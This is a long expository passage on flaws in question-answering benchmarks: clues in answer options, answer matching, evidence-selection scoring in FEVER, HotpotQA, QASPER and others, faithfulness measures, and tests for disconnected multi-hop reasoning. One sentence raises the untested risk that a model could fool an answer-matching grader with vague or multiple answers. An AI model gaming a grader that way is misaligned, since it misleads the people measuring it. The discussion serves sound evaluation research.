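Benchmark makers can write questions so that the options can't reveal the answer, instead of deleting questions. For *Possible Stories*, Ashida and Sugawara (2022) had online workers write several endings for each of 1,313 short stories. Other workers then wrote questions that each made one of four endings correct. In one story, Cindy puts up a short fence to keep groundhogs away from her vegetables. One question asks what would happen if there were other hungry animals, and another asks for the best outcome for her crops. Both questions have the same four endings as options but different correct answers.

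After training on the options alone, DeBERTa scored 29.1% on *Possible Stories*, compared with 46.6% on RACE and 57.2% on CosmosQA, another set of questions about everyday situations. Ashida and Sugawara also applied the test from *Competency Problems*. No word in the endings passed the strict threshold, while 84 words did in CosmosQA. This result is weaker evidence than the 29.1% score because *Possible Stories* has only 3,404 training questions, and a word needs a much stronger association to pass the threshold in a small dataset.

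The shared endings did not stop DeBERTa from answering questions without the stories. It scored 88.5% with the complete items and 86.4% without the stories, so the benchmark is a poor test of reading, though it can still test common sense. For example, a reader can pick a good harvest as Cindy's best outcome without reading about the fence. One of the workers complained that it was practically impossible to write questions that can't be answered without the passage.

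### More options

Adding wrong options makes lucky guesses rarer. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) asked models to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error among up to 100 sentences. This lowers the expected score for guessing from 25% with four options to 1% with 100. They used 30 faulty sentences and tested each one 1,000 times, changing the correct sentences and the order each time. The table gives accuracy in percent on the harder version of the task.

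| Model | 4 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 71.7 |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0 | 56.6 |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6 | 21.2 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81.2 | 14.0 |

HyperCLOVA X Think scores higher than A.X-4.0 with four options but far lower with 100. It also chose one of the first ten sentences in the list 53 percentage points more often than the position of the errors would justify.

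Lee and Son interpret the drops as a sign that scores with few options overstate competence. But some of the drop would occur even without shortcuts. Suppose a model always identifies the faulty sentence but has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each correct one. It would avoid all false alarms 97% of the time with three correct sentences, but only 37% of the time with 99. The longer test requires more precision, which a benchmark may or may not be meant to measure.

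Adding options also doesn't remove a clue in the correct answer. If the correct answer is always the longest, a program can find it among 100 options as easily as among four. Wrong options are also harder to write in most subjects. Any correctly spelled sentence can serve as a wrong option in this task, whereas a history question would need 99 plausible but false answers.

MMLU-Pro shows what can go wrong with just ten answer options. The added distractors, many of them machine-written, lowered models' scores as intended. But Balepur and colleagues used their BenchMarker toolkit to check the questions against rules teachers use for writing exams, and found more flaws than in MMLU. The share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with a distractor that was also correct rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic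 number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", but "does not change" is also an option and is marked wrong.

A language model made these judgements, and it agreed only moderately with people, so the percentages are rough. An implausible distractor raises scores because it is easy to rule out, while a second correct answer lowers the score of a model that knows the subject.

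### Repairs that leave or add clues

GoldenSwag is harder than HellaSwag for prompted models to answer from the options alone, but easier for a trained one. Balepur and colleagues found that after the cleaning, the share of questions with more than one correct ending fell from 18% to 4%, and differences in length became less common. These are improvements, but removing questions with two good endings also leaves a clearer contrast between endings that people wrote and endings that a language model wrote, which may help explain the results. Endings that don't fit the grammar of the question also became more common, rising from 68% to 79%.

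Rewriting questions automatically has the same difficulty. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and a large Qwen model tried to correct questions from TruthfulQA after being given a list of each question's writing faults. The share of questions with at least two faults fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a fault that the original did not.

### Removing the options

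Removing the answer options is the surest way to get rid of the clues in them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* does this and uses a second model, the matcher, to compare each free-form answer with a reference answer. This is easier than judging an answer without a reference, because the matcher doesn't have to be able to solve the problem.

The study measures agreement between graders with Scott's π:

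π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Scott's π is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Raw agreement would be misleading. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a grader that approves every answer is right 70% of the time, but its π is about −0.18.

The first test used difficult questions from MATH, a set of mathematics problems for which a program can check the answers by rule.

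| Method | Agreement with the rule-based check (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters was more reliable than a judge about 400 times its size that had no reference answer. The last two rows are harder to compare with the others because a matcher grades the answer that the model wrote, whereas a multiple-choice score comes from a separate attempt, and a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Still, in 85% of the disagreements for ordinary multiple choice, the model picked the right option but gave a wrong free-form answer. Random variation alone would also have produced many cases of the opposite kind.

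A correct average can also hide errors on individual questions. The model scored about 50% when it judged each option separately, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often disagreed about which questions it got right.

For questions answered in ordinary language, the study had people grade about 800 answers from MMLU-Pro and about 800 from GPQA-Diamond, a small set of graduate-level science questions. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Judges without a reference answer agreed less with human graders, and multiple-choice scoring agreed least.

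In the new ranking of 17 models on MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably, while small commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. The study suggests that developers had optimised the commercial models for conversation. Using a different matcher did not significantly change the ranking. Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points, so models had more room to improve on this benchmark than their multiple-choice scores suggested.

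Answer matching costs no more to run than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they are given options. Its main drawback is again reduced coverage. Many questions, such as "Which of the following is correct?", make no sense without their options, and others have several good answers. An automatic filter kept about 5,500 of MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions, and people accepted only 493 of the 800 they reviewed from that set. The remaining questions are mostly about science and engineering, with far fewer from law, history and psychology.

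The study did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. This is a risk because the matcher's instructions allow an answer to include extra possibilities as long as it covers the reference answer. The study recommends also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model that scores high only on answer matching would raise suspicion.

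## Requiring systems to select supporting evidence

Benchmark makers can leave the clues in and require systems to select evidence for their answers. Annotators mark the sentences or passages that support each reference answer, and the benchmark scores both the system's answer and its selected evidence. A system that guesses "yes" from the wording of a question then still has to find the text that shows "yes" is correct.

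Requiring evidence adds more for some questions than for others. The program that always returns the first four-digit number in a passage can also return the sentence containing that number, so it would get full marks for evidence when asked when the Ostrey school opened. A better question is "What did the village use to replace the roof of the school that opened in 1874?" The answer, "slate", is in the sentence about the storm, but a reader also needs the sentence about the opening to know that this is the right school.

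### Verdicts that need evidence

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a fact-checking dataset with a strict version of this requirement. Annotators turned Wikipedia sentences into 185,445 short claims, often changing their meaning. Annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information to judge, without knowing which sentence it came from. For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the verdict.

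About 17% of the claims require combining evidence from several sentences. One example is the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. One sentence places the riots in Los Angeles County, and a sentence on another page describes that county as the country's most populous.

A system gets credit for "supported" or "refuted" only if the verdict is right and the sentences it returns include a complete set of evidence. Returning only one of the two sentences about the riots earns no credit. If there are several complete sets, any one is enough. A verdict of "not enough information" requires no evidence.

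Thorne and colleagues' own system retrieved the five Wikipedia pages most similar to the claim, picked five sentences from them by word matching, and passed these to a model trained to judge the claim. It got 50.91% of the verdicts right, but scored only 31.87% under the evidence rule. The safest guess under that rule is "not enough information", because this verdict needs no evidence. A program that always gave it would score 33.3%, since each verdict is correct for a third of the test claims.

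The rule also does not penalize systems for returning extra sentences. Only 10.79% of the sentences the system returned were annotated evidence, but the others did not cause any of its verdicts to be marked wrong. They lowered only a separate F1 score for the evidence, which was 17.47%.

### Claims that give away the verdict

The claims in FEVER contain strong clues to their verdicts. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone, and it got 61.7% of the verdicts right. NSMN, a leading system that used evidence, was only about eight percentage points better.

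Most of the clues were negative phrases. A third of the claims in the development set are refuted, but refuted claims contained 90% of the uses of "did not", 96% of "yet to" and 97% of "refused to". Thorne and colleagues had tried to prevent this by highlighting altered claims that contained "not" as annotators wrote them. That may have led some annotators to choose phrases like "refused to" instead.

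General knowledge seems to have helped less. A simpler classifier given only the claim scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones.

Without evidence, a claim-only classifier can get credit only for "not enough information", so the rule limits it to 33.3%. If it were equally accurate on all three verdicts, it would score about 21%. But someone could easily attach it to a search program. The sentence search in Thorne and colleagues' system found a complete set of evidence for 44.2% of the claims that needed one. If the classifier's successes were unrelated to those of the search, the combination would score

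0.617 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.442) ≈ 0.39

This is seven points more than the original system scored, although the evidence would not influence the verdicts. A high score under FEVER's rule therefore shows that a system can find evidence, but not that it uses that evidence to reach its verdicts.

Schuster and colleagues built a test set to check whether systems use the evidence. For each original pair of a claim and its evidence, they wrote a second pair about a contrary fact. For example, the claim and evidence in one pair both describe Tim Roth as an English actor, while those in the other describe him as American. Swapping the evidence between the pairs gives each claim evidence that refutes it. Every claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a system that ignores the evidence gets exactly half of the full set right.

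Three systems that scored 81% to 86% on FEVER's ordinary supported and refuted claims scored 56% to 59% on the new pairs. Some of the new evidence is false, such as a sentence saying that Aristotle never visited Athens, and this could have lowered the score of BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia. It is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop, because the score of an older model with far less general knowledge fell just as much.

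Evidence can still help a model despite these clues. According to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa got 61.5% of FEVER's verdicts right from the claims alone and 88.9% when it also had the evidence. A later dataset, *FEVEROUS* (2021), was designed to limit artefacts and added table cells to the possible evidence. The system presented with it scored only 0.18 out of 1.

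### A joint score for answers and evidence

FEVER's rule gives no credit for partly correct evidence. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a score that gives partial credit, for a set of 112,779 multi-hop questions. Workers saw two related Wikipedia paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences they had used, which are called supporting facts. In the easier version, the system receives these two paragraphs mixed with eight similar ones. In the harder version, it must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

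The score combines the precision P and recall R of the answer's words with those of the selected sentences:

P(joint) = P(answer) × P(evidence)

R(joint) = R(answer) × R(evidence)

Joint F1 = 2 × P(joint) × R(joint) / (P(joint) + R(joint))

Suppose a system correctly answers "slate" to the question about the Ostrey roof, but selects the sentence about the storm and the one about the miller's will as evidence. The answer's precision and recall are both 1. Only one of the two selected sentences is right, and it is one of two supporting facts, so the evidence's precision and recall are both 0.5. Joint precision, joint recall and joint F1 are then also 0.5. A stricter joint exact-match score is 0, because it requires both the answer and the whole selection to be right.

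Some researchers multiply the answer's F1 by the evidence's F1, as in *Compiled Memory* (2026). This also gives 0.5 in the example, but the result can differ from joint F1. If the answer has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and the evidence has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, joint F1 is 0.5, while the product of the two F1 scores is 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.44.

The table shows exact-match scores, in percent, reported in *Select, Answer and Explain* (2019) for Yang and colleagues' original system and for QFE, a 2019 system. The last column is the product of the answer and evidence scores.

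| System | Answer right | Evidence right | Both right | Both right, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 44.4 | 22.0 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| QFE | 53.7 | 58.8 | 35.4 | 31.6 |

QFE answered correctly about nine percentage points more often than the original system, but its joint score was three times as high. For both systems, right answers and right evidence coincided only slightly more often than by chance. This is surprising if the systems used the evidence to find their answers.

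However, exact match is very strict. When Yang and colleagues compared one worker with several others, the answer and the evidence both matched exactly on only 52.3% of questions, although the worker's joint F1 was 82.55. Many of the systems' mismatches could likewise come from phrasing or from disagreement about which sentences to include as evidence.

The joint score can separate systems with similar answer scores. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) compares two systems with answer F1 scores of 63.8 and 63.6 but joint exact-match scores of 22.3 and 14.6. The second system had higher joint recall but lower joint precision, so it probably selected too many sentences.

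Improving a model's answers can worsen its choice of evidence. The method in *Compiled Memory* revises a model's instructions using lessons from earlier tasks. In an early version, the lessons covered only how to find the answer, and GPT-4o's answer F1 on HotpotQA rose while its evidence F1 fell. The researchers then added lessons about selecting evidence and told the model that better answers with worse evidence did not count as an improvement.

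Supporting facts also have artefacts. *A Simple Approach to Jointly Rank Passages and Select Relevant Sentences* (2021) found that 60% of the supporting facts in the training set are the first sentence of their paragraph. A program that identified the two right paragraphs would therefore find 60% of the supporting facts by returning the first sentence of each. Models can also learn subtler shortcuts to the evidence.

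### Long answers, paragraphs and snippets

Other benchmarks score the evidence separately from the answer. For *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues asked annotators to pick the first paragraph, table or list on a Wikipedia page that contained everything needed to answer a Google search query. This passage is called the long answer. Annotators could also mark a short answer within it, or report that the page had no suitable passage.

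Five annotators worked on each test question. If at least two of them picked a long answer, a system must return a passage that at least one of the five chose. Otherwise, it must return nothing, even if one annotator chose a passage. For example, if two annotators choose paragraph 3, one chooses paragraph 7 and two choose nothing, either paragraph is correct and returning nothing is wrong.

A program can score some points here without reading the question. Always returning the first paragraph gives 27.8 F1 on the development set, compared with 54.8 for the best system Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained and 73.4 for a single annotator. Since 79% of the pages also appear in the training set, a program can copy the passage chosen for the most similar training question, which gives 32.4.

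In QASPER, clues help much more with the answers than with the evidence. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) describes its 5,049 questions about papers on language processing, written by people who had read only the title and abstract. Other specialists then answered from the full paper and marked the smallest set of paragraphs, figures or tables that contained the answer.

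QASPER's evidence score is F1 over the selected items. If several annotators answered the question, the system gets the highest of its scores against each annotator. If one annotator marked paragraph 4 and another marked paragraphs 4 and 9, either selection earns a perfect score.

| Input or method | Answer F1 | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 22.5 | – |
| Question and full paper | 32.8 | – |
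| Random paragraph | – | 1.3 |
| Word matching | – | 9.2 |
| Best trained model for evidence | – | 39.4 |
| People | 60.9 | 71.6 |

The question-only model got about two thirds of the answer score of the model that read the whole paper. On yes/no questions it nearly matched that model, scoring 66.4 against 70.3. It also did well on unanswerable questions, where declining to answer gets full marks. But picking a paragraph at random as evidence scored almost nothing, because few of a paper's many paragraphs are evidence.

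The annotations can also leak the answer if a model receives them as input. Unanswerable questions have no marked evidence, and neither do some questions whose answer is "no" because the paper never mentions something. When Dasigi and colleagues gave models the marked evidence, they left out the scores for yes/no and unanswerable questions, because a model could get many of these right just by noticing that the evidence was missing.

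Researchers still use QASPER's evidence to test search methods. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), a word-matching search ranked a paragraph marked as evidence first for only 22.7% of questions. So word overlap is a much weaker clue than in SQuAD, although a research paper also has far more text to search than a SQuAD paragraph.

BioASQ allows smaller pieces of evidence. Biomedical experts write the questions and provide reference answers, relevant articles and snippets (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023, *BioASQ-QA*). A snippet can be any stretch of text, and systems identify it by the article and the positions of its first and last characters (*An overview of the BIOASQ large-scale biomedical semantic indexing and question answering*).

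Systems may return up to ten snippets, and *Adaptive Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) explains how they are scored. Precision is the share of returned characters that the experts also marked, and recall is the share of the experts' marked characters that the system returned. If the experts marked 200 characters and a system returns 300, of which 150 overlap, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.6.

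*Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 competition had 280 new test questions. Experts marked an average of 12.4 snippets per question in the first batch, so to find them all, a system sometimes had to cover several with one longer snippet. The competition scores answers separately from snippets, so choosing poor snippets doesn't lower the answer ranking of a system that answers from memory.

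### Whether the selected text mattered

All of these rules compare a system's selection with an annotator's. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) call selected text plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if the model relied on it. A selection can be plausible without being faithful, as when a search program supplies convincing evidence but the classifier reads only the claim.

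ERASER brings together seven datasets with marked evidence and proposes two measures of faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its chosen answer when it sees the whole input x, and let r be the selected text. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the model relied on the selected text, removing that text should lower the model's confidence a lot, giving a high comprehensiveness score. Keeping only that text should barely change its confidence, giving a sufficiency score close to zero. The sufficiency score measures the effect on the model, so it doesn't establish whether the text contains everything a reader would need.

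Suppose two models answer "yes" to the question of whether the Ostrey school opened before 1900, and both select the sentence with the date.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence with the whole passage | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Confidence without the selected sentence | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Confidence with only that sentence | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Sufficiency | 0.05 | 0.01 |

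The models would score the same on answers and evidence, but model B hardly uses the sentence. Its sufficiency score is better because a model that answers from the question alone stays confident whatever text it receives. A good sufficiency score therefore shows little about whether a model uses its evidence unless comprehensiveness is also high.

Comprehensiveness can be misleading too. If the passage gave the date in two sentences, deleting one might not lower model A's confidence, even if the model had relied on that sentence. Deleting text, like other edits, can also leave an unnatural passage.

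DeYoung and colleagues used these measures to compare ways of finding the words that most influence a model's prediction. Attention uses the weights a model gives to words while processing them, and LIME repeatedly alters the input to see how the prediction changes. The table gives results for one model on MultiRC, a reading benchmark whose questions require information from several sentences. Agreement with people runs from 0 to 1, and the other columns are averages over selections ranging from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

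| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| Random words | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

Attention agreed best with the human annotations, but deleting the words it selected lowered the model's confidence only slightly more than deleting random words. LIME did much better on both measures of faithfulness, but it had an advantage because it selects words by a procedure similar to the one that produces these scores.

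A system can also use one model to select text and a second model that sees only the selection. DeYoung and colleagues regard such selections as faithful by construction, and don't report the two measures for them. That is too generous for FEVER, where the second model must also see the claim. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, RoBERTa saw only the claims and chose correctly between "supported" and "refuted" for 79.1% of them. The second model could therefore do well while making little use of the selected text.

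### Missing and insufficient evidence

The accuracy of an evidence score depends on the annotations, which are usually incomplete. To measure how much FEVER's annotators had missed, Thorne and colleagues had experts search all of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for evidence on 1% of the claims. The ordinary annotators had marked 72.36% of the evidence that the experts found. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, one expert added 34 sentences, most of them about his films.

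A system that finds one of these missing sentences gets no credit for it. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 of their system's errors and found valid new evidence in 21.85% of them. Even if the verdict had been right in all of those cases, counting the new evidence would have raised the score by at most 15 points, from about 32% to 47%.

The omissions may also favour some search methods over others. By default, annotators saw the page about the claim's main subject and the pages linked from its introduction, and they had to add any other page by hand. Evidence elsewhere on Wikipedia was probably easier to miss, which would put systems that search more widely at a disadvantage.

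Annotators can also mark too little evidence. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 FEVER examples and found that 91.2% were correct. Most of the others had the right verdict but insufficient evidence. It can be hard to decide how much evidence is enough. For the claim that Shakira is Canadian, the guidelines recommended "not enough information" if the evidence only called her a Colombian singer, because a person can have two nationalities.

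Even careful annotators may choose different passages. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 people annotate the same questions, and for a question about the material in a light bulb's filament, they chose seven different passages that mention tungsten. The choices usually varied less, and the most popular passage accounted for 83% of all passages chosen. Accepting any of five annotators' choices therefore removes much of the problem, but it requires five times the annotation work.

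That work is expensive. Each annotation in Natural Questions took 80 seconds on average, so the published version took about 8,600 hours of labour, including the repeated annotations. QASPER needed people who could follow research papers, and Dasigi and colleagues paid them an average of $25 an hour.

Checking only the evidence that systems return takes less work. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes a competition based on FEVER in which annotators reviewed any new evidence from the participants and the organisers added it to the test set. In Synergy, a branch of BioASQ for developing topics, experts judge the returned snippets over several rounds and decide when there is enough evidence to answer a question. These methods add missing evidence that current systems find, but a later system may find evidence that nobody has reviewed.

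### Language models as judges of evidence

Recent benchmarks use language models to recognise evidence that doesn't exactly match an annotator's selection. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 2,099 questions about the works of five Chinese prose writers, and each question comes with quotations that support its answer. A language model judges how many of the quotations' main points appear in the text a system returns, which gives evidence recall. It also judges how many of the returned passages support the answer, which gives evidence precision.

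The judge agreed with people on 91.2% of its recall decisions and 88.4% of its precision decisions. A judge that rejected every passage would do about as well on precision. It would be right about 89% of the time on a typical sample, because the five search and memory systems in the study had an average precision of about 11%. A measure that corrects for chance, such as Scott's π, would be more informative.

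The answering model scored 10.7 out of 100 without any text and 77.4 with the marked quotations, so the questions require evidence. The table gives results for three of the five systems.

| System | Evidence recall | Evidence precision | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 88.3 | 2.1 | 69.1 |
| LLM-Wiki | 88.7 | 15.7 | 67.5 |
| Mem0 | 65.4 | 20.2 | 52.8 |

Across systems and levels of difficulty, answer scores correlated at 0.96 with evidence recall and at −0.39 with evidence precision. Difficulty must explain part of the correlation with recall, because questions that draw on more documents are harder both to find evidence for and to answer. But when Wu and colleagues had one system return 15 passages instead of 5, its recall rose from 67.2 to 76.7 and its answer score from 54.8 to 61.4, while precision fell by half.

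Ranking these three systems by evidence F1 would have put Mem0 first and HippoRAG2 last, the reverse of their order by answer quality. But precision still matters. With a different answering model, LLM-Wiki's more focused selections led to better answers than HippoRAG2's on questions that needed three or more documents, although the two systems had almost the same recall. Low precision also makes answers harder to check, since only about one in 50 of the passages HippoRAG2 returned supported the answer.

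## Finding the right evidence without connecting it

A multi-hop question is meant to need two or more supporting facts, and the reader should need one of them to know how to use another. But a program could answer "slate" to the question about the Ostrey roof, and select both supporting sentences, without connecting them. It only needs to find a sentence containing "1874" and, separately, a sentence about a roof. It would then get full marks on HotpotQA's joint score.

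### Reading one paragraph at a time

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a system that cannot connect paragraphs. Each HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs. For each one, BERT reads the question and that paragraph alone, proposes an answer, and estimates how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. The system returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. It scored 67.1 F1, while the best system on the public leaderboard at the time had 69.8.

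One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve was set up to protect. A reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that the bonobo used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without using the paragraph about the reserve.

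People can also find answers without connecting the evidence. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 "bridge" questions, in which a person, place or thing links the two supporting paragraphs. With all ten paragraphs, the students scored 87.4 F1. A different group scored 82.1 without seeing the supporting paragraph that lacked the answer.

The researchers then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. In 35, the other paragraphs were too weak as distractors, as with the bonobo, and better distractors could fix these questions. Another 26 contained more description than a reader needs, which better distractors could not fix. One asks about the founder of Kaiser Ventures and adds that he was known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, although the company had only one founder. Eight more needed only one fact, and four had wrong or ambiguous answers.

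The system did worse on comparison questions, which make up about a fifth of HotpotQA. It scored 54.5 F1 on those that clearly need both paragraphs, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. That is close to chance, because most of these questions have two possible answers.

Min and colleagues also tried to find better distractors. They took 50 Wikipedia paragraphs similar to each question and chose the eight that their own system rated most likely to contain the answer. The system's score fell to 46.8 with these distractors, but recovered to 60.1 after it was trained on items with distractors chosen the same way. Either most questions could still be answered from one paragraph, or the selection method had left a new pattern for the system to learn.

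Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a system that scores each sentence separately and only has to pick one that contains the answer. It succeeded on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for picking a sentence at random. On WikiHop, the Wikipedia part of QAngaroo, it succeeded on 66.1%, compared with 6.5% at random. Finding the sentence is easier than giving the answer, so these figures may overstate how many questions can be answered from one sentence.

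One of their examples asks where a hotel company connected with the Oberoi family has its head office. The intended reasoning goes from the family to The Oberoi Group, then to Delhi. But the sentence about Delhi contains "hotel company" and "head office", so word matching finds it directly.

### The test for disconnected reasoning

These systems show that high scores are possible without connecting facts, but not how much ordinary systems, which see all the paragraphs together, rely on answering this way. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call this disconnected reasoning and present a test of how much a system relies on it. The test works for any system that gives a confidence with each answer.

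Their example asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One supporting fact says the Cold War started in 1947, and another says India became independent that year. A good reader uses the year in one fact to find the other. A system can also find each fact separately, without connecting them, if it looks for the only fact about the Cold War and the only fact that says when a country became independent. It still returns India and both facts.

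The test works as follows:

1. Split the supporting facts into two groups, with at least one fact in each.
2. Make two reduced contexts. Each keeps all the irrelevant paragraphs but only one of the groups.
3. Run the system on each context separately.
4. Take the answer that has the higher confidence, and combine the two selections of evidence into one set (their union).
5. Score the result by the benchmark's usual rules.

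Suppose a system answers "India" with confidence 0.8 and selects the fact about India when it is given the context without the Cold War fact. Without the India fact, it answers "Korea" with confidence 0.3 and selects the Cold War fact. The combined output is "India" with both facts, which is completely correct, although the system never received the two facts together.

With more than two facts there are several ways to split them. Each of *n* facts can go into either group, which makes 2ⁿ arrangements. Two of these leave a group empty, and the rest come in mirror-image pairs, so the number of splits is

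(2ⁿ − 2) / 2 = 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1

For two facts, this is 2 − 1 = 1. For three facts, A, B and C, it is 4 − 1 = 3: A against BC, B against AC, and C against AB. The test tries every split and counts the best result. If a system correctly uses B to find C but finds A independently, only the first split would reveal this, because the other two separate B from C.

Trivedi and colleagues measure how much of a system's score disconnected reasoning could supply by taking the lower of the system's ordinary and combined scores on each question. XLNet had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, and disconnected reasoning could supply all but 17.5 points. A much simpler neural network scored 60.2, with about the same number of points that disconnected reasoning could not supply. On a joint score for answers and supporting paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead of the simpler network, but disconnected reasoning could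 supply all but three points of that lead.

Selecting evidence in pieces was even easier. When the researchers trained XLNet directly on the reduced contexts, its combined selections scored 91.2 F1 for supporting paragraphs and 75.7 for supporting sentences. The ordinary XLNet, given the full context at once, scored 83.9 for sentences.

### What the test can miss

The test shows what a system can do when it sees the facts separately, but the system may do something different when it sees them together. Similarly, a high hypothesis-only score doesn't prove that a model ignores the premise when it has one. Some questions also don't need both facts. A careful reader could name the founder of Kaiser Ventures from one paragraph, and the test would count this as disconnected reasoning. It would also count lucky guesses on yes/no questions.

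Prior knowledge is a more serious problem for current models. A language model probably knows that the Cold War began in 1947. If the context lacks that fact, the model can recall the year and use it to find India, making the connection the question asks for. Trivedi and colleagues accept that their test would unfairly penalise such a model.

The test can also overestimate how well a system reasons. It detects only one kind of bad reasoning, so a system that combines facts in a meaningless way could pass. A system might also fail on a reduced context because such inputs are unfamiliar, which would make its reasoning look more connected than it is. To check this, the researchers trained the systems on 1% or 5% of the reduced contexts, and the results barely changed. A version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time also scored almost the same on the test as on the ordinary questions, as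 expected.

Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, applied the test to four systems, one of them again XLNet. BERT scored 74.2 F1 on answers, and disconnected reasoning could account for 47.5 of those points. They then tried to prevent such reasoning by adding up three predictions during training: one based on a single paragraph, one on the remaining paragraphs and one on all the paragraphs together. The aim was for the first two to capture the shortcuts.

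The method reduced disconnected reasoning more in the choice of supporting sentences than in the answers. For BERT's choice of supporting sentences, the part of the score that disconnected reasoning could supply fell from 64.1 to 54.6, while the ordinary score fell by only one point. For BERT's answers, that part fell by just two points, and for the answers of another system, DFGN, it rose from 44.5 to 48.3.

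### Recognising that a fact is missing

The remedy that Trivedi and colleagues propose relies on a weakness of disconnected reasoning. A system that never used the Cold War fact to find India will still answer "India" when that fact is missing. As the second piece of evidence, it may pick a fact about another war that began in 1950, even though the years don't match.

They therefore turn each question with two supporting facts into three items:

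- the context without the first fact, which is insufficient
- the context without the second fact, which is also insufficient
- the context with both facts but without one irrelevant paragraph, which is sufficient

Removing an irrelevant paragraph from the third version gives all three the same number of paragraphs, so the count can't reveal the label. A system must correctly say whether the context is sufficient in every version. If it does, it gets its usual score on the third version; otherwise, it gets zero for the question. A program that always says "insufficient" therefore gets zero. Three supporting facts would require seven versions: six that each remove one or two of the facts, and one that keeps all three.

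The researchers then trained XLNet specifically for disconnected reasoning to measure how high it could score. Its answer F1 was 59.8 on ordinary HotpotQA and 40.7 on the transformed version. This 19-point drop is in the score that disconnected reasoning can reach, not in the score of an ordinary system.

The two figures are not fully comparable, because the second also requires judging sufficiency correctly. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the stricter rule alone doesn't explain the drop. They also had workers check 115 irrelevant paragraphs. Only two could have replaced a supporting paragraph, so few of the "insufficient" labels were wrong.

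A score of 40.7 still leaves plenty of room for shortcuts. A system can check separately for a fact about the start of the Cold War and a fact about independence, and call the context sufficient if it finds both. Harder distractors make this shortcut less effective, and combining them with missing facts works better than either change alone. On a joint measure of answers and supporting sentences, disconnected reasoning could score 47 F1 on a version of HotpotQA with added misleading paragraphs, 36 on the version with missing facts, and 33 on a version with both.

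### Building questions from connected steps

Testing for missing facts repairs existing questions. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) instead built about 25,000 questions so that each step in answering them depends on the previous one.

A system can sometimes do better on a multi-hop question by skipping steps. Suppose it answers each step correctly with probability *p*, and can answer the last step with probability *r* without having done the others. Doing all *k* steps succeeds with probability *p*ᵏ. If *p* is 0.8 and there are four steps, that is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, so a system with an *r* of 0.5 does better by skipping to the last step. A good multi-hop question therefore needs *r* to be well below *p*ᵏ.

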